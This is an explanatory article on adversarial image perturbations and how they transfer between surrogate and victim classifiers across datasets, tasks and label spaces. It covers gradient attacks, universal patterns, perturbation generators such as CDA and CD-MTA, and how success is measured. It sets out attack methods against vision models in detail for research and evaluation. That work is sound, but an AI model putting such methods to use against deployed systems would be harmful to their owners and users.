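# Cross-domain and cross-task transfer of adversarial image perturbations

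## What does it mean for a perturbation to cross datasets and tasks?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that makes a neural network err, although a person would see little or no difference between the two versions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and named the altered images adversarial examples. In one demonstration, they changed a series of unrelated photographs very slightly, and AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled every one of them "ostrich".

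An image altered to mislead one network often misleads another, even one with different layers or different training examples. Researchers call this transfer. It lets an attacker target a network they cannot inspect. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose internals they can inspect, and then shows the altered image to the victim model. In most transfer experiments, both networks are trained on the same photographs with the same list of categories. The question here is how much of the effect remains when the victim was trained on X-rays, birds or house numbers instead, or when it locates objects rather than classifying whole images.

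### What the budget limits

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, and each number lies between 0 and 255. Write the whole list of numbers as $x$ and the perturbation as $\delta$, so that the altered image is $x+\delta$. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any single number:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

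With a budget of 10, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 110 to 130. The budget does not limit how many values change, so in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, all 150,528 values may change by the full 10. After adding the perturbation, the attack sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 255 to 255, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as value-clipping. Budgets of 10 and 16 are the most common. Papers that scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write a budget of 16 as 16/255.

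The budget is an imperfect proxy for how visible a perturbation is. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted it as a natural notion of similarity between images and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future work. Some papers cap the perturbation's total length (its Euclidean norm) rather than the largest single change, so their numbers are not comparable with those for a maximum change of 10 or 16.

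### How a gradient attack finds the perturbation

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the output for image $x$ departs from the correct label $y$. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image so that the loss rises:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The tool for this is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$. It has one entry for every pixel value, and the sign of the entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation, the same procedure that supplies gradients during training, computes it in one pass. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

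$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, to explain why such tiny changes do so much damage. If every input changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The budget $\epsilon$ stays fixed while $n$ can reach many thousands, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size lacks this effect because its changes cancel on average. In their test on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the one-step attack raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was about 64 on the 0–255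 scale, which is large but leaves such nearly black-and-white digits legible.

For a linear model the single step is the best possible attack. Deep networks are only roughly linear, and the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

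Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. For example, with a budget of 10 and a step size of 4, a pixel value of 120 goes to 124, 128 and then 132 if the gradient keeps pointing upward. The projection returns it to 130, where it stays until the gradient changes sign.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They used two datasets of very small images and tested only attacks on the network that supplied the gradients, so their evidence does not show how the result carries over to another network.

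The attack described so far is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss for that label.

### From surrogate to victim

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines untargeted transfer between a surrogate model and a victim model. An altered image that misleads the surrogate, $f_s(x+\delta) \ne y$, transfers if it also misleads the victim, $f_v(x+\delta) \ne y$.

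An attack that works well on the surrogate can transfer badly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared attacks on 1,000 images with a budget of 16, using ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, as the surrogate. Ten small gradient steps misled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, but misled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on only 36.5%, and the vision transformer ViT, whose architecture is quite different, on 7.5%. A single large step misled the surrogate less often (49.2%) and VGG-16 more often (54.6%). Most likely, repeated optimisation fits the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate. Adding momentum, which steadies the direction by accumulating earlier gradients, raised the ten-step attack's success to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on ViT. The surrogate and victims were all standard ImageNet-type classifiers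 with the same categories, so these gaps come from the networks alone.

Szegedy and colleagues had already varied the training data. They split the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST into two halves and trained small networks on each. Perturbations made on a network trained on the first half raised the error of a differently shaped network trained on the same half to 26.2%. They raised the error of a network trained on the other half to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When the perturbations were enlarged by roughly 40%, the error of the other half's network rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Changing the training images therefore weakened transfer considerably but did not eliminate it, and the amount of transfer depended heavily on the strength of the perturbation. The experiment did not test transfer between data sources or tasks,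 since both halves came from MNIST and both networks classified the same ten digits.

### Per image, universal, or from a generator

The gradient attacks above need a new optimisation, and access to the surrogate, for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that adding one fixed pattern to every image is often enough to fool the classifier. Their algorithm starts from an empty pattern and goes through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would, then trims the pattern back to the budget. It repeats this until the pattern changes the labels of the desired share of the set.

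With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10, the pattern computed on the classifier VGG-19 changed the predicted label of 77.8% of 50,000 unseen photographs, a share called the fooling rate. The same pattern, without adjustment, had fooling rates of 53.6% to 73.5% on five other networks. A pattern computed on GoogLeNet transferred less well, at 39.2% to 46.2%, so the choice of surrogate matters for universal perturbations too.

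A perturbation generator is a separate neural network that takes an image and returns a perturbed version. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained such networks to produce either a different perturbation for each picture or one for all, and reported that they were considerably faster in use than iterative attacks. During training the surrogate stays frozen, and only the generator's weights change, in whatever direction makes the surrogate err more. Its raw output can exceed the budget, so a final step confines it. Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, write this step as

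$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\big(\min(x+\epsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x-\epsilon))\big)$$

where $G(x)$ is the generator's output. Once training ends, a single pass through $G$ perturbs any image, and the attacker no longer needs the surrogate. But a generator has to learn from some collection of images, and so does a universal pattern. Whether those images must resemble the victim's is one part of the cross-domain question. The other part concerns the surrogate.

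### What the attacker lacks

Researchers usually test transfer between ready-made models for one benchmark, because such models are easy to obtain. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) points out that this practice gives the attacker a surrogate trained on exactly the victim's dataset, and that it has probably produced "overly optimistic estimates of transferability". *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) similarly objects that the owner of a deployed model is unlikely to reveal what it was trained on. Success rates from the usual test therefore apply to an attacker who knows the victim's training data.

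The table separates the things an attacker may lack. A label space is the list of classes a classifier can output.

| Setting | Victim's weights | Victim's training images | A classifier trained on the victim's dataset | Victim's label space | A model for the victim's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual transfer test | lacks | has | has | has | has |
| Data-only cross-domain transfer | lacks | lacks | has | has | has |
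| Full cross-domain transfer | lacks | lacks | lacks | lacks | has |
| Cross-task transfer | lacks | usually lacks | usually lacks | lacks | lacks |

In data-only cross-domain transfer, the attack is trained on images from a different domain, but its surrogate model is trained on the victim's dataset. Naseer and colleagues, for example, trained a generator on paintings against a ResNet-152 classifier for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The generator fooled VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, on about 87% of ImageNet's validation images. Although it was trained on paintings, the generator got a great deal of information about photographs through the surrogate, which had been trained on them.

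Full cross-domain transfer removes that help. In the same paper, Naseer and colleagues used ChexNet, a chest X-ray network, as the surrogate and trained the generator on X-rays too. With a budget of 10, the generator changed VGG-19's label on 40.8% of ImageNet images, compared with 23.6% for random noise of the same budget. On ResNet-50 the figures were 22.0% and 18.1%. The paper's abstract gives success rates as high as about 99% at this budget, but those must come from attacks with an ImageNet surrogate, because with the X-ray network as surrogate no generator passed 49% on any of the three reported victims, whatever images it was trained on. Both kinds of attack are called "cross-domain", and most of the difference in their results comes from what the surrogate was trained on.

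In cross-task transfer, the victim model performs a different task from the surrogate model used to compute the perturbation. An attacker might compute a perturbation on an ImageNet classifier, add it to a street scene, and give the result to an object detector, which outputs a list of boxes with a label for each. A detector has no single label to flip, so these attacks often rely on feature disruption, the distortion of the surrogate's intermediate activations. Poursaeed and colleagues used generators of similar design to fool both classifiers and segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Their result shows that the method works for several tasks, but leaves open whether a perturbation made for one task works on another.

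Experiments do not always fit one row. Inkawhich and colleagues divided ImageNet classes into two disjoint groups and trained the surrogate on one and the victim on the other, which changed the label space but not the source of the photographs. Their targeted attack also sent some unaltered images to the victim beforehand to learn which surrogate class could stand in for the desired victim class (cats for leopards, for example), information that a pure transfer attack does not use. No-box attacks are another mixed case, with no queries and no model trained on the victim's dataset, but a few images of the kind the victim classifies.

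### The datasets that recur

Zhang and colleagues treated ImageNet as the attacker's only source, on the grounds that it is large, covers most everyday categories and has many public models, and tested the attack on seven other collections. Most cross-domain experiments draw on the same small stock:

- ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to vehicles, with 1.2 million for training and 50,000 for validation.
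- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, of everyday objects and animals in 10 and 100 classes.
- SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, also 32 by 32 pixels.
- CUB-200-2011 covers 200 species of birds, many of which differ only in small markings.
- Stanford Cars has 196 classes of car.
- FGVC Aircraft has 100 classes of aircraft.
- ChestX-ray is a collection of chest radiographs labelled with signs of disease.
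- COCO shows everyday scenes with the position and outline of each object, and serves mainly for detection and segmentation.

These datasets also differ in image size and contrast. Zhang and colleagues used images of 448 by 448 pixels for their bird, car and aircraft classifiers, nearly 200 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR image. They found that pixel values vary about twice as much in ImageNet as in SVHN, so a perturbation budget of 10 is larger relative to the image's contrast for an SVHN house number than for a typical ImageNet photograph.

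## How is success measured when the two models have different labels?

Papers on transfer usually report one percentage for each attack and victim model, but some count every prediction that changes, while others count only correct predictions that become wrong. The two counts can differ widely when the victim is inaccurate or sensitive to noise.

### From changed predictions to a success rate

For $N$ test images, the fooling rate, or share of predicted labels that the attack changes, is

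$$FR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f_v(x_i+\delta_i) \ne f_v(x_i)\big]$$

where $f_v(x_i)$ is the label that the victim assigns to image $x_i$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. The correct label does not appear in the formula. An image that the victim misclassified from the start therefore counts as a success if the attack moves it from one wrong label to another.

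Accuracy after attack is the share of all test images that the victim still labels correctly once the perturbation is added. Many papers instead report how far accuracy drops from its level on unaltered images. A stricter measure is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the victim gets wrong afterward.

In an invented example, a victim model classifies 1,000 images and gets 800 right. An attack changes 400 of its predictions. Of those, 300 had been correct, and the other 100 were wrong both before and after the attack.

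| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Accuracy after attack | 500 of 1,000 | 50%, a drop of 30 points |
| Success among images first classified correctly | 300 of 800 | 37.5% |

The attack changes the victim's prediction on half of the 200 images the victim had misclassified, but on only 37.5% of those it had classified correctly. Real victims often show the same pattern, because misclassified images tend to lie near the boundary between two classes. An inaccurate victim can therefore make an attack's fooling rate look better.

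Random noise also changes predictions. If noise of the same budget changes 180 of the 1,000, the noise baseline is 18%, and the attack exceeds it by 22 points. This difference can be much smaller than the percentage of predictions the attack changes, as it was when Naseer and colleagues used their chest X-ray generator against ResNet-50.

Noise that changes each pixel value by +10 or −10 at random is a fairer comparison for a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 10 than noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. The attack changes almost every value by the full 10, while the uniform noise has a root-mean-square size of about 5.8.

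None of these measures reflects how severe the error is. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond “Flipping the Label”*, point out that about 12% of ImageNet's categories are dogs, and that the fooling rate counts a switch between two breeds the same as a switch from a dog to a vehicle. In one of their examples, one attack made GoogLeNet label a mixing bowl as eggnog, which is usually photographed in a bowl, while another made it label the bowl as a viaduct.

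They proposed a fooling rate at rank $K$, which counts an attack as successful only if the original label drops out of the victim's top $K$ guesses. On 10,000 images that the victims classified correctly before the attack, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, almost always swapped the top two labels and never pushed the original label below third place. An attack can therefore have a fooling rate near 100% even if the original label always stays in the top three. This matters most for victims with many similar classes, such as the bird classifiers.

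### Measures for detection, segmentation and retrieval

Networks for other tasks do not output one label per image, so researchers measure how far the task's usual score falls.

- **Mean average precision (mAP)** is the standard score for object detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true box sufficiently, often by at least half of their combined area. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision summarises the trade-off between the two as the confidence cut-off varies, and mAP is its mean over all classes.
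- **Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU)** is the standard score for segmentation. If a network marks 60 pixels as road, 80 pixels really are road, and 40 pixels are in both sets, the two sets together cover 100 pixels and the score for road is 0.4. The mean over all classes gives mIoU.
- **Rank-1 accuracy** is common in retrieval, where a network searches a gallery for images that match a query. It is the share of queries for which the top result is a correct match, for example another photograph of the same person.

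A 30-point drop can be a much larger relative loss on one of these scores than on another. A detector that falls from 40 to 10 mAP loses three quarters of its score, while a classifier that falls from 95% to 65% accuracy loses less than a third. Noise also lowers these scores, so they need the same baseline. *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for the HEART software library, recommends reporting the loss of performance against the attacker's effort, such as perturbation size or number of queries.

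### Why a targeted attack needs a shared class

Gu and colleagues define untargeted transfer using a single correct label that both networks should predict. When the label spaces differ, no such label exists, but the fooling rate can still be used because it only compares the victim's predictions with and without the perturbation. For example, an attacker can perturb an image to move a chest X-ray network's prediction away from "pneumonia", then check whether the perturbation changes a bird classifier's prediction.

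A targeted attack has to lower the surrogate's loss for a chosen class, so it has no gradient to follow if that class, say "leopard", is not among the surrogate's labels. Targeted success, the share of images that the victim assigns to the chosen class, therefore depends on some link between the victim's class and something the surrogate can represent. The chance level of targeted success is also much lower than that of the fooling rate. A victim that assigned classes uniformly at random would output the target class 10% of the time with ten classes and 0.5% of the time with 200.

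### Finding a stand-in class

Inkawhich and colleagues used the victim's predictions to link the two sets of labels. A classifier assigns one of its labels to every image, even an image of something it was never trained on. They ran the victim on unaltered images from each surrogate class and recorded its predictions in a class correspondence matrix, which shows how often the victim assigns images from each surrogate class to each of its own classes. If the victim labels many house cats as big cats, "house cat" becomes the proxy class for an attack aimed at "big cat".

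The attacker does this step once, before making any perturbation, and needs only the victim's predicted labels. Inkawhich and colleagues call the number of queries small, but in their largest experiment they passed the whole ImageNet validation set through a victim, which took 50,000 queries, or 50 for each surrogate class. That is still few compared with attacks that send thousands of queries for every altered image. The matrices looked much alike for victims of different architectures, so an attacker might avoid queries altogether by reusing a matrix or guessing obvious pairs.

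They then compared two ways of pushing an image towards the proxy class. The output-layer attack, the targeted momentum iterative method (TMIM), takes gradient steps with momentum to lower the surrogate's ordinary classification loss for the proxy class. The feature distribution attack (FDA) works on the surrogate's intermediate layers. For each proxy class and each chosen layer $\ell$, the attacker first trains a small auxiliary classifier that estimates the probability $p$ that the activations $f_\ell$ come from an image of that class. The perturbation then maximises

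$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}} \left[ p\big(y_{proxy}\mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\|f_\ell(x+\delta)-f_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|f_\ell(x)\|_2} \right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of chosen layers. The first term makes the activations resemble those of the proxy class, and the second moves them away from those of the original image. The weight $\eta$ was only $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$, so the first term dominates. Inkawhich and colleagues expected FDA to transfer better because the surrogate's exact class boundaries have no meaning for a victim with other classes.

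Both attacks used a budget of 16, ten steps of size 2, and several surrogates at once. The researchers chose FDA's layers by attacking one surrogate with another, so this tuning required no queries to the victims.

For the first two tests they built 30 broad classes, each from five ImageNet categories, and assigned 15 to the surrogates and 15 to the victims. In Test 1 the two sides shared general concepts such as dogs, cats and vehicles, but had different kinds of each. In Test 2 they put all four dog classes on the surrogate side and all the cats and road vehicles on the victim side. Each of these tests used six victim architectures, with accuracies of about 94% to 97%. The third test used standard ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and three victims trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 categories.

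They scored only images that the victim originally classified correctly and that did not already belong to the chosen class. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the victims. "Error" is the share of images the victim now gets wrong, and "target" is the share it assigns to the chosen class.

| Test | Victim class | Proxy class | TMIM error / target | FDA error / target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
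| 1 | large vehicle | small vehicle | 26.3% / 6.2% | 75.8% / 65.3% |
| 1 | snake | lizard | 31.6% / 12.3% | 69.8% / 56.5% |
| 1 | beetle | insect | 29.6% / 8.1% | 68.0% / 32.0% |
| 1 | large vehicle | boat | 25.2% / 1.1% | 59.9% / 2.1% |
| 2 | large vehicle | train | 29.5% / 8.1% | 60.8% / 44.8% |
| 2 | house cat | spaniel | 26.0% / 5.1% | 59.7% / 22.5% |
| 2 | fungus | fruit | 25.5% / 2.2% | 51.7% / 5.6% |
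| Places365 | shoe shop | shoe shop | 58.0% / 3.5% | 94.8% / 80.8% |
| Places365 | barn | barn | 58.1% / 2.0% | 85.1% / 20.9% |
| Places365 | campsite | mountain tent | 56.0% / 2.0% | 88.9% / 59.5% |
| Places365 | hot spring | geyser | 53.2% / 0.1% | 83.7% / 6.6% |

The feature attack beat the output-layer attack by a wide margin on nearly every pair. TMIM's error rate in Tests 1 and 2 stayed between about 24% and 32% regardless of the proxy, which suggests that it disturbed predictions generally more than it pushed them in a chosen direction. Inkawhich and colleagues report no noise baseline, so it is unknown how much of that error plain noise with a budget of 16 would have caused. The missing baseline matters less for the best targeted results, since noise would not be expected to turn most snakes, dogs and monkeys into large vehicles.

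A strong entry in the matrix did not guarantee success. When boats stood in for large vehicles in Test 1, the attack misled the victim models on 59.9% of images, but they predicted "large vehicle" on only 2.1%. That is less than the roughly 4% expected if the errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes. Using a class with the same name in both datasets did not reliably help either. Eight of the 20 Places365 pairs did this, and their targeted success ranged from 20.9% for barns to 80.8% for shoe shops.

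The averages also cover only the 11 pairs with the strongest correspondence in Test 1, so the researchers never attempted six of the victim's 15 classes, including butterflies and computers. They depend heavily on the starting images too. Attacks aimed at "snake" succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images, so a test set with more monkeys would have given a higher score.

In a further experiment, they continued each attack by querying the victim and using its outputs to estimate its gradient. With lizards standing in for snakes, the feature attack alone reached 56% targeted success, and adding 1,000 queries per image raised this to 86%. A query attack alone reached 41% with the same number of queries. Only the 56% measures transfer, because the 86% also depends on queries to the victim.

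### Using an example image instead of a class

A single picture can also specify the target. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) presents the Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA), which trains a perturbation generator that takes two images, the one to alter and an example of the class the victim model should report. One encoder processes both images, another module merges the example's features into those of the first image while keeping their spatial layout, and a decoder turns the result into a perturbation with a budget of 16.

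During training, the main loss compares the altered image $x'$ with the example $x_t$ at an intermediate layer $l$ of the surrogate:

$$L_{feat} = 1 - \frac{f_l(x')\cdot f_l(x_t)}{\|f_l(x')\|\,\|f_l(x_t)\|}$$

The loss falls as the two sets of activations point in more similar directions. It doesn't use class labels, so the generator can accept an example of a class that neither it nor the surrogate was trained on. A second, smaller loss makes the same comparison using the generator's own encoder. The researchers trained on 200 ImageNet classes and found that layers with a 14 by 14 grid of activations worked best, while the surrogate's final outputs generalised worse to new classes.

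Their measure of success requires an example image of every target class, which they took from the evaluation set of the victim's dataset in their tests. They argue that a real attacker would have such an image, since someone trying to impersonate a person to a face recognition system knows whom they want to impersonate. The attacker still needs to know one of the victim's classes and have a picture of it, which an untargeted cross-domain attack does not require.

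Gonçalves and colleagues also accuse earlier work of data leakage. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), for instance, aims to attack without access to the victim's data, but they list it among the attacks that compute their loss on a classifier trained on the victim's dataset. Such attacks are cases of data-only cross-domain transfer.

The table compares CD-MTA with two earlier generators. CGNC receives a text description of the target class, and GAKer receives an example image that the surrogate encodes. The table gives targeted success with a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on ImageNet, averaged over all target classes. For birds, aircraft and cars, the victim was also a ResNet-50, trained on the corresponding dataset. STL-10 is a set of object photographs in ten classes.

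| Victim's dataset | Classes | Even guessing | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 10% | 9.87% | 2.00% | 19.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 9.86% | 3.60% | 11.76% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10% | 10.24% | 3.90% | 6.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 1.00% | 0.82% | 4.02% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.54% | 1.14% | 9.07% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 1% | 1.74% | 1.18% | 13.37% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 0.56% | 0.48% | 8.87% |

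CGNC's scores match random guessing on every dataset except aircraft. A perturbation that made the victim give every image the same label would produce the same scores, because it would succeed for one target class and fail for all the others. CD-MTA's 11.76% on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that it controls which label the victim gives, and on STL-10 it scored below both CGNC and random guessing. Its results on birds, aircraft and cars are much more convincing, at 13 to 18 times the rate of random guessing. Shared pretraining may explain part of this, since the code that tgoncalv published as *Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA)* loads these victims from weights trained with DCL, a method that usually starts from an ImageNet network.

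An ineffective attack can score below chance, because the original and example images always came from different classes. Against an accurate victim that ignored the perturbation, the attack would score close to zero, so the 6.69% score on STL-10 could reflect some influence on the victim. A run with random noise would help settle this, but Gonçalves and colleagues report none for these seven datasets.

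On the 800 ImageNet classes left out of the generator's training, CD-MTA reached 56.9% against ResNet-152, 33.4% against VGG-19 and 8.9% against ViT, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. However, the surrogate had already learned those classes, since it was an ImageNet classifier with all 1,000 outputs. The much lower scores on birds, aircraft and cars better indicate how well the attack works when neither the generator nor the surrogate has learned the target classes.

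Random noise was the baseline in a test of whether the generators had merely memorised their training classes. The test used 40,000 altered images made from the 800 left-out classes and examined those that the victim models got wrong. With random noise, about 20% of the wrong answers were among the 200 training classes, as expected if errors spread evenly over 1,000 classes. The share was similar for CD-MTA but about 30% for CGNC and GAKer, which had pushed some images towards their training classes instead of the requested class.

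## Can a generator trained on paintings or X-rays fool an ImageNet classifier?

A generator trained on paintings can change an ImageNet classifier's label on about 99% of photographs when its surrogate was also an ImageNet classifier, but the figure depends heavily on the surrogate and target networks. When the surrogate was a chest X-ray network, generators outperformed random noise by 3.5 to 25 points at a perturbation budget of 10. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports both results, and later papers call its method CDA, for cross-domain attack.

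### From GAP to CDA

CDA took most of its design from GAP, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues. GAP multiplies its generator's output $G(x)$ by $\min(1, \epsilon/\|G(x)\|_\infty)$, which scales down the whole perturbation so that no value exceeds the budget $\epsilon$. An earlier network by Baluja and Fischer also turned images into adversarial ones, but it set no fixed limit on the size of the change. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) describes a similar generator from the same period, whose training loss also penalises large perturbations.

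Poursaeed and colleagues trained and tested GAP on ImageNet photographs. With VGG-16 as both surrogate and victim, it changed the label on 66.9% of images at a budget of 7, 80.8% at 10 and 88.5% at 13. Transfer was uneven. A universal GAP pattern made on VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 89.6% of images and ResNet-152 on 52.2%, while a pattern made on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on only 31.9%. (These patterns had a limit on total length, not on each pixel value.)

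Naseer and colleagues kept the frozen surrogate but changed the training images, the loss and how the budget is enforced. Their generator outputs a whole image, and the projection clips each pixel value separately, so one extreme value no longer shrinks the rest of the pattern. Any value that exceeds the limit is set exactly to it.

At each training step, the surrogate processes the original paintings and the generator's altered versions, and the loss compares the two sets of outputs. The paintings need no labels, because the surrogate's prediction for the unaltered painting can serve as the label. A portrait gets whichever of ImageNet's 1,000 classes scores highest, however poorly it fits, and the generator learns to push the surrogate's output away from that class.

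Naseer and colleagues trained their generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics, 10,000 chest X-rays or ImageNet's training photographs. For attacks on ordinary classifiers, they trained for ten epochs (passes through the collection) on each of the three smaller sets.

### The relativistic loss

An ordinary classification loss depends only on the surrogate's output for the altered image. CDA's relativistic cross-entropy also uses its output for the original. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the surrogate's raw scores, one per class, for the original and the altered image, and let $y$ be the label. The ordinary loss (CE) and the relativistic loss (RCE) are

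$$CE = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k}} \qquad\qquad RCE = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

Training raises the loss. Under RCE, the label's score must therefore fall from its starting value by more than the other scores do. The gradients have the same form:

$$\frac{\partial CE}{\partial a'_i} = p'_i - [i=y] \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial RCE}{\partial a'_i} = r_i - [i=y]$$

Here $p'_i$ is the surrogate's probability for class $i$ on the altered image, $r_i$ is the same calculation applied to the score differences $a'_k - a_k$, and $[i=y]$ is 1 when $i$ is the label $y$ and 0 otherwise.

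Suppose the surrogate gives the label a probability of 99.9% and the generator has not yet changed the image. The ordinary gradient on the label's score is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, which gives the generator almost no training signal. All the score differences are zero, so $r_y$ is 1/1,000 and the relativistic gradient is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999.

Naseer and colleagues argue that the relativistic gradient is larger in general. Rewriting $r_y$ shows when this is true for the label's score:

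$$r_y = \frac{p'_y}{\sum_k p'_k\, e^{a_y-a_k}}$$

If $y$ is the class that the surrogate chose for the original image, no exponent is negative, so the denominator is at least 1 and $r_y$ is at most $p'_y$. The relativistic gradient on the score for $y$ is then at least as strong as the ordinary one. Naseer and colleagues also claim an advantage for images that the surrogate misclassified before any perturbation, but the relativistic gradient can be weaker there when $y$ is the true label. For example, if there are two classes and the surrogate gives the true one a score of 0 and the wrong one a score of 2, the ordinary gradient on the true class's score starts at −0.88 and the relativistic one at −0.5.

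A larger gradient alone does not make a better generator. Naseer and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps by the size of recent gradients, so a uniform increase would change little. A more likely benefit is that images the surrogate classifies with high confidence keep contributing to training. A conference reviewer objected that *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* did not explain the fundamental reason why the loss helps.

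In their reply to reviewers, which NeurIPS published with the paper, Naseer and colleagues added a test on unseen classes. They split ImageNet's classes into two halves of 500 and trained VGG-16 from scratch on each. Gradient attacks with the relativistic loss transferred better to unseen classes than the same attacks with the ordinary loss. This is useful evidence because the two networks shared no pretraining, but the attacks optimised each image separately instead of using a generator.

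The direct test of the loss used generators trained on paintings with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and measured fooling rates on ImageNet's validation images.

| Loss | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | SqueezeNet | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 79.21% | 78.96% | 69.32% | 66.45% |
| Relativistic cross-entropy | 86.95% | 85.88% | 77.81% | 75.21% |

The gain is 7 to 9 points on every victim, but it seems to depend on the surrogate. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) retrained GAP and CDA on paintings with five ImageNet surrogates and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 10. The fooling rates below are averaged over the four victims other than the surrogate.

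| Surrogate | GAP | CDA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 48.0% | 62.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2% | 57.7% |

CDA was clearly better with VGG-16 and ResNet-152 as surrogates and no better with the other three. With comics as training images and DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, GAP beat CDA on all four other victims. Naseer and colleagues tested the loss with one of the surrogates where it helps, so their table probably overstates its general benefit. However, *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) again reports that CDA beats GAP on bird, car and aircraft classifiers, although both do much worse than later ImageNet-trained generators.

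### Where the 99% comes from

The paper's abstract reports success rates of about 99% at a perturbation budget of 10. Those results are for attacks in which only the training data came from another domain, usually with VGG-16 or VGG-19 as the surrogate. The table gives fooling rates at the same budget, with results on the surrogate itself in italics. The universal pattern is the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

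| Surrogate | Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CDA, paintings | *99.58%* | 98.97% | 47.90% |
| VGG-16 | CDA, comics | *99.83%* | 99.56% | 58.18% |
| VGG-16 | CDA, ImageNet photographs | *99.75%* | 99.44% | 52.64% |
| VGG-16 | Universal pattern | *78.30%* | 73.10% | 63.40% |
| ResNet-152 | CDA, paintings | 86.95% | 85.88% | *98.03%* |
| ResNet-152 | CDA, ImageNet photographs | 95.40% | 93.26% | *99.02%* |

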